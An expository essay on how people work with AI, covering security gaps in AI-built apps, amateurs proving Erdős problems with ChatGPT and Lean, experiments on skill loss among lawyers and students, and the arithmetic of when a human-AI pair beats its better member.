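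Security is harder still to test this way, because an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users would never try. A website can work perfectly for its owner and every customer while letting any stranger download its customer list. *IACDM* (2026) describes how the security researcher Matt Palmer wrote a script in March 2025 to scan apps from the public showcase of Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. The weakness he found, listed as CVE-2025-48757, was that rules about who could read and change an app's data were missing or inadequate. Using their own apps would have given the owners no reason to suspect a problem.

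So far, few studies have directly measured software made by people who can't read code. Most of the large studies cover professional developers, whose colleagues review each change before it goes into the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms, comparing earlier adopters of AI tools with later ones. Coding assistants and agents both raised the amount of coding developers got done, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software that firms produced. Agents also made checking a burden even for these professionals, as reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

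The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) takes its name from the practice of describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. It cites less reassuring figures from the analytics company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Developers who write more code will produce more bugs, so the rise in bugs per developer alone proves little. The rise in incidents per change is more worrying because a larger number of changes doesn't explain it. However, the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so AI may not have caused these increases.

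These firms at least had people to review the code. At Google, according to the same review, AI generates 75 per cent of new code and engineers approve it. A non-programmer who builds an app alone has no engineer to check it, so the faults that slow down code review in a firm would stay in the app.

They would also make it harder to change later. An expert data scientist in Ma's study said that when AI builds the whole process, it is difficult to go back because he doesn't know where to look. Someone who can't read the code has to ask an agent to find and fix each fault, then judge the repair by running the program again. This matters very little for a prototype that a product manager shows to colleagues and then throws away. But if the company wants customers to use the prototype, an engineer will have to read the code first, which will take up some of the time that the product manager saved.

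## Amateurs solving open problems in mathematics with AI

Non-experts have an unusually good way to find out whether an AI's mathematical work is right, because a computer can now check each step of a proof. A proof also covers every case, while trying out a program tests only some of the cases it will meet. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old from south-west England with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture from 1966.

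The conjecture is one of more than 1,000 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from minor puzzles to deep questions. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Price and his friend Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving batches of them to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price then pasted each solution into a new chat to have it checked, and repeated this until the answer looked workable.

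### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős scored such sets by adding 1 ÷ (n × log n) for every number n in the set, where log is the natural logarithm. The example scores about 0.91, and the set of all prime numbers has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that when all the numbers in a set are large, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved an upper limit of about 1.399 but could not lower it to 1.

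On 13 April, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. His prompt appears in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion started by pr337h4m. In the prompt, he told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of creative proof-writing, and asked for a full proof or disproof. The model worked for 80 minutes. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price didn't know the problem's history and thought the answer "looked like a right solution". He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was important and told the experts.

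*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a tidied version of the proof that shows the idea most clearly. The proof uses a random sequence that starts at 1 and in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 3, 12, 60. A primitive set can share at most one number with this sequence, because the smaller of any two numbers in the sequence divides the larger. The chances of the sequence hitting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chance of hitting a large number n is close to 1 ÷ (n × log n), the set's score can't be much more than 1 either.

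The difficulty is finding a random rule that produces those chances. Earlier work had implicitly relied on always dividing a number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4. The new rule divides 12 by 3 about 44 per cent of the time, and by 2 or by 4 about 28 per cent of the time each. These probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
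|---|---|
| Listing the problem on a public website | Bloom |
| Picking it and writing the prompt | Price |
| Finding the proof | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Recognising its importance | Barreto |
| Translating it for a computer check | Software from the company Math Inc., used by Barreto |
| Rewriting it, relating it to earlier work and extending it | Lichtman, Terence Tao and six co-authors, including Price and Barreto |

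Experts judged the result new, though it used known tools. Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that people who had tried the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that human taste and convention had led players to overlook. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is relatively unimpressed by AI's results so far, told Castelvecchi (2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*) that it was "reasonably interesting". Lichtman also called ChatGPT's original write-up "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant.

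### How Lean checks a proof

Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. Asking a chatbot to check them helps, but Castelvecchi reports that language models still miss many errors and flag some that don't exist.

Lean is a more reliable check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person or an AI system must write the numbers as 2a and 2b, show that their sum is 2(a + b), and justify each step from a definition, a basic rule of logic or a result Lean has already checked. Many such results are in a shared library called Mathlib. Lean rejects the proof if a step is missing or wrong, even if the proof looks convincing to a reader.

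A small part of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) notes that users can also export a proof and check it independently, which guards against a fault in any one checker. Someone who accepts a proof this way must trust the checker and understand what the theorem states, but needn't follow the argument or trust its author. Price could therefore know that ChatGPT had proved the conjecture without being able to judge the proof.

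In May, Castelvecchi described the proof of problem 1196 as one of the few that software could translate into Lean automatically. By November, Taylor was offering instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own results.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks the theorem as typed, which may not be the theorem the user meant. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers. A careless translation of a conjecture about differences could therefore produce a much easier claim, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it.

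In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, says that about 45 per cent came with some Lean code and recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the article adds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is an intermediate result. The code does prove that result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

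Comparing the statements takes some knowledge, though much less than checking the proof. A patient amateur could manage it for primitive sets, which need only division and logarithms, but probably not for Lech's conjecture. Sometimes even the original question is unclear, as it was for problem 728, Price and Barreto's first lasting success. They solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, and Barreto checked the solution with another AI tool, Aristotle. Tao described this as a solution in the spirit of the problem, as reconstructed by the website's community, which had judged what Erdős meant.

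A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that AI had solved problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Such rediscoveries were common. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature.

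A proof may also be checked without anyone understanding it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge posted four pages of text and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Reading the archive at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. The proof is correct, but Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution to a century-old math*, asks whether anyone will ever understand it.

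Problem 1196 shows what expert understanding can add to an AI-generated proof. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He writes that AI made the first two very fast, but digesting the proof still needed expert attention. Within three weeks, Alexeev and colleagues had generalized the method, used it to settle further conjectures and found a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman had published in 2023. They also used AI for much of this work, but people's main contributions to the shorter proof were the kind of sequence to use and two of the lemmas (supporting results). Price's prompt, by contrast, had contained no mathematical ideas beyond the problem itself.

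### Expertise, selection or only the question

Price clearly did better with AI than he could have done alone, but it is much more doubtful that he added anything to what the AI could do. Arb Research later ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight runs produced a proof, in 38 to 67 minutes each, according to the discussion on the website's page for the problem, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*. These runs are close to an AI-alone condition, and Price's case resembles task C in the invented scores, where the pair beat the experts but the AI could have done so by itself.

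The reruns do have one advantage, because by then people knew the problem was worth running the AI on for an hour. In April, somebody had to choose it from hundreds of open problems. But Price did not choose it for any mathematical reason. He told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems".

His wording may have helped elicit the proof. OpenAI used similar encouragement in July, when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to solve another old problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, says that all it took was telling the model not to give up. Writing such prompts is a skill, but anyone can copy a good one.

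AI companies can also have a model try every problem on a list instead of relying on an amateur to choose one. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. For its October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results and that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, and it soon withdrew three such papers because of a wrong sign.

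In these results, someone gave the model a question from a list and ran it, much as Price had. OpenAI had a longer list and a stronger model. The hobbyists' advantage was that they started early. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, despite the companies' interest.

Success rates are hard to compare because nobody knows how many problems the hobbyists tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this by giving every model the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none. A low score was to be expected, because Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026, after AI had solved many others. People may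 be able to help the models solve more, but the study didn't test whether amateurs could.

Some amateurs bring expertise. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. In November 2025 he posted a partial solution to an Erdős problem that he had worked out without AI. Tao thought he had found a flaw in it, but van Doorn convinced him that the argument was right. He now takes ideas from language models, then simplifies and generalises them. He says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, but that his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Nobody has measured the difference between the proofs, but rerunning Price's prompt would not supply van Doorn's contribution.

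### Credit and understanding

Bloom's website credits the solution of problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, "prompted by Price", and Price is also one of the paper's eight authors. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving people no credit for anything standard AI tools can reproduce, but crediting them for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Given the ten reruns, Price would get little credit under this rule beyond that for choosing the problem.

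Others care less about who gets the credit. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or AI make the discoveries. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to value deep understanding and judgement more, and priority and publication records less.

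Faster discovery can also get in the way of understanding. Bloom complains that people without much mathematical background have had AI write and check papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human will ever read. Even Lean's supporters see a danger in haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean could greatly help exploration and discovery, but a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage.

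Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Van Doorn continues, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and does not want to hire a machine that plays it better.

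## What remains when the AI is taken away

Wouter van Doorn solved part of an Erdős problem by himself before he began using ideas from language models, so he could continue without them. Researchers usually score people who work with AI only while they have it, so it is harder to know whether most of them could do the same. In a three-month experiment with American patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts of junior and senior lawyers alike. On a later task without AI, only the seniors did better than colleagues who had never had the tool.

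### The patent-lawyer experiment

A patent application contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. A main claim covers the invention as a whole, and dependent claims add detail to it. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied lawyers who write such applications at 11 firms that regularly work for Google.

*Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use an unreleased Google writing tool and 43 to use standard legal software without generative AI. The tool could rewrite passages on request, comment on a draft as different kinds of editor might, and look for inconsistencies.

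After ten days, everyone had up to two hours to turn a main claim, figures and notes into five to seven dependent claims and a description of the invention. After 90 days, they did a harder drafting task and a "redlining" task, in which they corrected and commented on an existing draft. The AI group could use the tool for drafting, but the researchers told everyone to do the redlining without AI.

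Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary, describes the redlining task. An AI system wrote the draft, which was full of errors in substance and style. Patent lawyers watch for "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow an inventor's rights. Two attorneys from an independent firm, who did not know who had used AI, graded each piece of work on five criteria, including accuracy and whether the patent would hold up in court.

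AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90, mainly because fewer drafts were weak. Junior lawyers, defined as those with fewer than seven years' experience, seemed to gain more than seniors, but the difference could be due to chance.

On the redlining task, seniors who had spent three months with the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors who had used the tool did no better on average than other juniors, but fewer of their scores were mediocre and more were either poor or good. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

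### How much the lawyers' results can support

Calling AI a skill-disequalizer requires the juniors' and seniors' gains to differ, and the trial was too small to show that they do. Only 24 juniors finished the redlining task, seven of them in the control group. A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors may have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much. For the seniors, with 45 people against 22, the margin is about 0.5, slightly more than the gain itself, though adjusting for differences between firms could narrow it.

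The plan registered before the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers. The researchers recruited 133, and 91 finished every task. About a third of each group dropped out, so dropouts probably didn't favour either group by much. The plan also had lawyers redlining drafts in both rounds, but they did so only in the second, so there is no early redlining score to compare with each lawyer's later one.

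The seniors' gain may also be narrower than an improvement in legal judgement. They had just spent three months working on text that AI had helped to write, and then they corrected a draft that AI had written. They may only have learned where such text tends to go wrong, which is useful but might not help much with a draft by a human colleague.

Google ran and funded the study, and six of the seven authors work there. But the finding about juniors is probably not one a company would choose to advertise.

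### Other tests without AI

The table shows the lawyers alongside four other groups. Each group is compared with similar people who didn't have AI. The figures for developers and school students come from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments.

| People | While they had AI | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior patent lawyers | Better drafts | 0.45 standard deviations better |
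| Junior patent lawyers | Better drafts | No average difference |
| BCG consultants doing data science | Much better work | No difference |
| Developers learning a new code library | No significant time saved | 17% lower quiz score |
| School students with an ordinary chatbot | 48% better in practice | 17% lower exam score |
| School students with a chatbot that gave hints | 127% better in practice | No detectable difference |
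| Undergraduates studying a new topic | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Test scores 0.21 standard deviations better after a week |

After their tasks, the BCG consultants answered five technical questions, such as the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that those who had used ChatGPT knew more, and they compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that adds strength only while a person wears it. Five questions could easily miss a modest amount of learning. The other consultants had spent up to three hours with ordinary programming resources and knew no more afterwards, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT held anyone back.

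Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 developers to work with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower than the other group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group didn't save a significant amount of time either, so in this case they gained little to offset their lower scores.

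The school trial, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, had nearly 1,000 students, far more than the trials with lawyers, developers or undergraduates. The exam results showed that the ordinary chatbot was a failure, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school judging it by completed practice work might have thought it a dramatic success.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found more encouraging results among customer-support agents who used an AI system that suggested replies during chats with customers. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, the study covered 5,000 agents at a large software firm, and AI raised the productivity of new and less skilled agents by 34 per cent but did very little for the most experienced.

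Occasional outages of the AI system gave the researchers an unplanned test of how agents performed without it. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that during these outages, agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents also get faster with ordinary practice, so the AI may not account for all of the improvement. But if they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have slowed to about their old speed.

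### The average effect

Pooling the experiments gives a small or moderate benefit, but the averages are hard to interpret. Fan cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that puts ChatGPT's average effect on students' performance at a Hedges' g of 0.7. Reviews that separate work done with AI from later work without it find a short-term boost, but whether it lasts is much less certain.

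Another pooled estimate, for mathematics education, is 0.42, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.72. It probably overstates the benefit, because the review found substantial signs that positive results were more likely to be published.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten programming studies and finds an average effect on learning of 0.14 standard deviations. This means the average student who learned with AI would do better than about 56 per cent of those who learned without it. The interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so AI could slightly reduce learning on average. Some of the studies let students use AI during the test, which if anything should have raised the average.

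Many of the experiments are too small to be much use on their own. In a review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21 per cent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. An average near zero also obscures the differences that matter most to a teacher or employer. The school trial alone produced a clear loss with one chatbot and none with another.

### Answers, hints and the first attempt

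Bastani's two chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4, but the researchers instructed one to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. They randomly assigned students to the chatbots, so the comparison is the strongest evidence that the type of help matters. The hints only prevented the loss, though, and students who used them did not do detectably better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

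Other experiments found similar effects. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, those who had used AI later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it, mostly because of people who had asked it for solutions. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or fix their code scored far lower.

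*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a similar split among the undergraduates in the table. These 211 students had 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students who used AI as a tutor still had their gains a week later, but those who had it write for them did not. The second finding rests on only roughly seven students, since about 70 per cent of the AI group used AI and 9 per cent of those handed over the writing.

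In these last three studies, people chose how to use the AI. The students who asked for explanations may have been more capable or curious, and so would have learned more anyway. The results are persuasive mainly because they agree with those of Bastani's study, where students didn't choose how to use the AI.

It also seems to help if the person tries first. In a trial with 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding to others with empathy, and the AI then assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, the largest gain in any of these experiments. Psychologists have long known that effortful practice, such as recalling a fact instead of looking it up, often makes learning last longer, and an assistant that does the difficult part removes that effort.

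But effort isn't always necessary. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. People who only read an AI-written letter, without being able to edit it, did just as well as those who used the tool, so a good example was apparently enough. Effort can also be wasted. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who got only prompts to reflect on their work often did nothing with them, and the odds that a student would revise were about three times higher with direct advice.

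These results may differ because the AI's answers are more worth remembering in some tasks than in others. A reader can reuse features of one cover letter in the next, and a good reply to a customer will work for the next customer with the same problem. But the solution to a maths exercise is of little use in an exam with different numbers unless the student has understood the method. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for why the support agents learned from ready-made answers and the school students didn't.

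Time spent is another likely cause. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and those with AI spent slightly more of it reading and searching, and less writing. When the time isn't fixed, people with AI may finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of answers on a commercial maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their later scores on that material fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones, which strongly suggests that some used a chatbot when unsupervised.

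### What the person already knew

Autor's explanation is that only lawyers with a solid understanding of the field could use AI to improve their skills. A senior lawyer can compare a suggested claim with hundreds she has seen and notice why it is better or worse than her own, while a junior may accept it without seeing what makes it good. Marketing specialists at IG seemed to have the same advantage over the technologists in judging a draft article.

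Neither the customer-support study nor *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) supports a general rule that beginners learn nothing from working with AI. In the customer-support study, the newest agents gained the most, and the agents kept at least some of their speed when the AI failed. In the 2026 study, less educated adults kept a modest part of their gain after losing access to AI, but they were tested immediately afterwards on the same problem, so the paper does not call the result learning.

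Yao's study of competitive programmers offers some support for Autor. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website where nothing stops people from using AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6 per cent less than the average. Among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the signs had no clear link to improvement. The signs are ambiguous, because better programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt. The elite users may also differ from the others in motivation as much as in knowledge.

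Chess players faced a similar choice decades earlier. According to research that Yao cites, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced their opponent, so they still had to find their own moves. Prior knowledge may therefore matter most when the AI can do the whole task, because the learner then has to know which parts are worth doing without it.

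### Whether lost skill matters if AI is always there

If the AI is always available, a poor score in an unassisted test might not matter. Ashby's man on the quay doesn't care how much the crane driver can lift by hand, and a customer with a broken program doesn't care what the support agent knows without the AI. Outages are usually short, and AI is improving so quickly that a skill that takes five years to learn may no longer be needed by the end. On this view, the 17 per cent loss in Bastani's exam is a poor guide to the students' prospects.

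Yao accepts that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that it becomes harmful wherever the AI is absent or makes mistakes. In one study, after hospitals introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel, doctors working without it found at least one growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent. Unlike the school students, these doctors already had the skill, so they may have lost some of it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the study only compared two periods, and something other than AI may have changed between them.

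Mistakes are a more serious objection than outages because they happen while the AI is working normally. A patent lawyer remains responsible for what she files. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that official American guidance requires her to check a filing's accuracy whether or not AI wrote it. If she can't redline a draft without help, she can't check it properly.

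A user could ask a second AI to check the first, and for some work that will be enough. The proof checker Lean can already verify a proof for someone who doesn't understand it. Nothing comparable exists for a patent claim, and a flaw in one may not show until years later, when a rival's lawyers look for a way around it. The case for letting a skill lapse is therefore strong where something other than the user's own judgement can catch the errors, and much weaker in patent law.

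Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that junior lawyers become competent by doing demanding drafting and research under supervision, work that AI can now take over. A firm can get better drafts from its juniors this year and still have fewer senior lawyers able to review them in ten years. Brookings makes the same argument about expertise in general. This is still a prediction, because 90 days of one writing tool can't show what happens over a career, but a firm that waits for that evidence will get it only when its current seniors retire.

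## When a human-AI pair beats its better member

The doctors in Goh's trial and the novices answering questions on molecular biology scored lower with AI than the AI scored alone. But the amateurs of ZackS finished ahead of every engine that played alone in their chess tournament. Whether a pair beats its better member depends mainly on how it settles disagreements.

### Rescued and spoiled answers

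Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions separately, and the person then gives a final answer. Each question gets three digits, for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use the eight possible combinations, or "reliance patterns", to work out when synergy occurs.

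| Pattern | What happened |
|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final answer |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final answer was wrong |
| 101 | The person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (over-reliance) |
| 011 | The person accepted the AI's correction |
| 010 | The person rejected the AI's right answer (under-reliance) |
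| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final answer was right |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer |

The pair's accuracy is the total probability of the four patterns that end in 1. The AI's accuracy is the total for the four with 1 in the middle. Patterns 111 and 011 appear in both totals, so they cancel out in the difference:

pair − AI = P(101) + P(001) − P(010) − P(110)

If the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree, 001 and 110 never happen. That leaves:

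pair − AI = P(101) − P(010)

pair − person = P(011) − P(100)

Synergy requires the pair to beat both the person and the AI. The pair beats the AI if the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than she introduces by overriding its right answers. When the AI is the better of the two, this is the only condition that matters, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

Suppose a novice answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, an AI answers 90 correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the novice is.

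| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Novice wrong | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The novice can correct at most six of the AI's wrong answers and could wrongly overrule 36 of its right ones. If she corrects three and wrongly overrules six, the pair gets 54 + 3 + 30 = 87 right. That is 27 more than she gets alone and two more than an expert who scores 85, but three fewer than the AI gets alone.

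Her judgement in this example is better than chance. She overruled the AI nine times and was right three times, whereas nine cases picked at random would have included only one or two AI mistakes. She still lowered the score, because overruling the AI raises it only if she is right more than half the time.

An expert who settled disagreements with the AI as well as the novice does would do better. If the expert is right on 85 questions, only he is right on 8.5 and only the AI is right on 13.5. If he keeps his own answer on half of the 8.5 and a sixth of the 13.5, the same proportions as the novice, the pair gets 92 right, two more than the AI alone. The pair improves because the expert has more correct answers to questions the AI gets wrong, and fewer wrong answers that could replace the AI's correct ones.

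The better the AI is, the less a person can add. If the AI were right on 99 of the 100 questions, there would be, on average, less than one question that the novice got right and the AI got wrong.

Real pairs sometimes abandon answers they agree on. When there are more than two options, a team may also settle on an answer that neither member first proposed, according to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). The longer formula covers these cases, and Campagner and colleagues show that synergy is still possible if the gains from correction outweigh any net loss from abandoning agreed answers.

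### The "dominance trap" in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurred in seven earlier studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's right answer when they were wrong |
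|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

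Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians using it did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people who work with a stronger AI rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

In the four studies without synergy, under-reliance on the AI explains the results much better than over-reliance does. The clinicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 9 to 15 per cent of the cases where they could have, but they rejected the AI's right answer in 59 to 84 per cent. The radiologists reading knee scans would have scored 80 per cent instead of 77 by copying the AI every time.

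The paper recommends slowing people down, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Clinicians in all seven studies already did this, and it may have made them hold on to their first answers. A stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements, so each careless overruling is more likely to do harm. In these studies, deferring to the AI more often would have helped.

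The three successes also call for caution. None of the studies had a group that looked at the cases again without AI. In the ulcerative colitis study, the clinicians got 70 more answers right out of 4,336 after seeing the advice. A net 37 of those 70 came from cases where they changed answers that the AI had agreed with, which a second look alone could explain. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists and only 12 images.

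### When both make the same mistakes

The worked example assumed independent errors, in which case a pair with perfect judgement would score 96. If the novice also got all ten of the questions the AI missed wrong, she could not correct any of them, and the pair could score at most 90. If she got all ten right, perfect judgement would take the pair to 100. Two members who make different mistakes can therefore form a better team than two who are each more accurate but make the same mistakes.

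Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine what this means for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is at the task in hand. Their main model concerns numerical forecasts. A person who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, a person who wants to be sure of gaining from the AI needs a stricter condition to hold:

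γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error)

γ and δ are covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together. γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40 per cent of the variation in her forecasts is error, γ must be below 0.2. For an expert with only 10 per cent error, γ must be below 0.05. A good forecaster can therefore be sure of gaining only from an AI that hardly shares her mistakes. If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, she can be sure of gaining from any reliably informative AI.

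Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 43 social-science experiments, the errors had a modest correlation of 0.216. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.963.

That second figure probably overstates how alike people and models are, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The error scores are also strangely high, at 0.514 for the people and 0.451 for the model. Someone who always answered "50 per cent" on yes-or-no questions would score 0.25.

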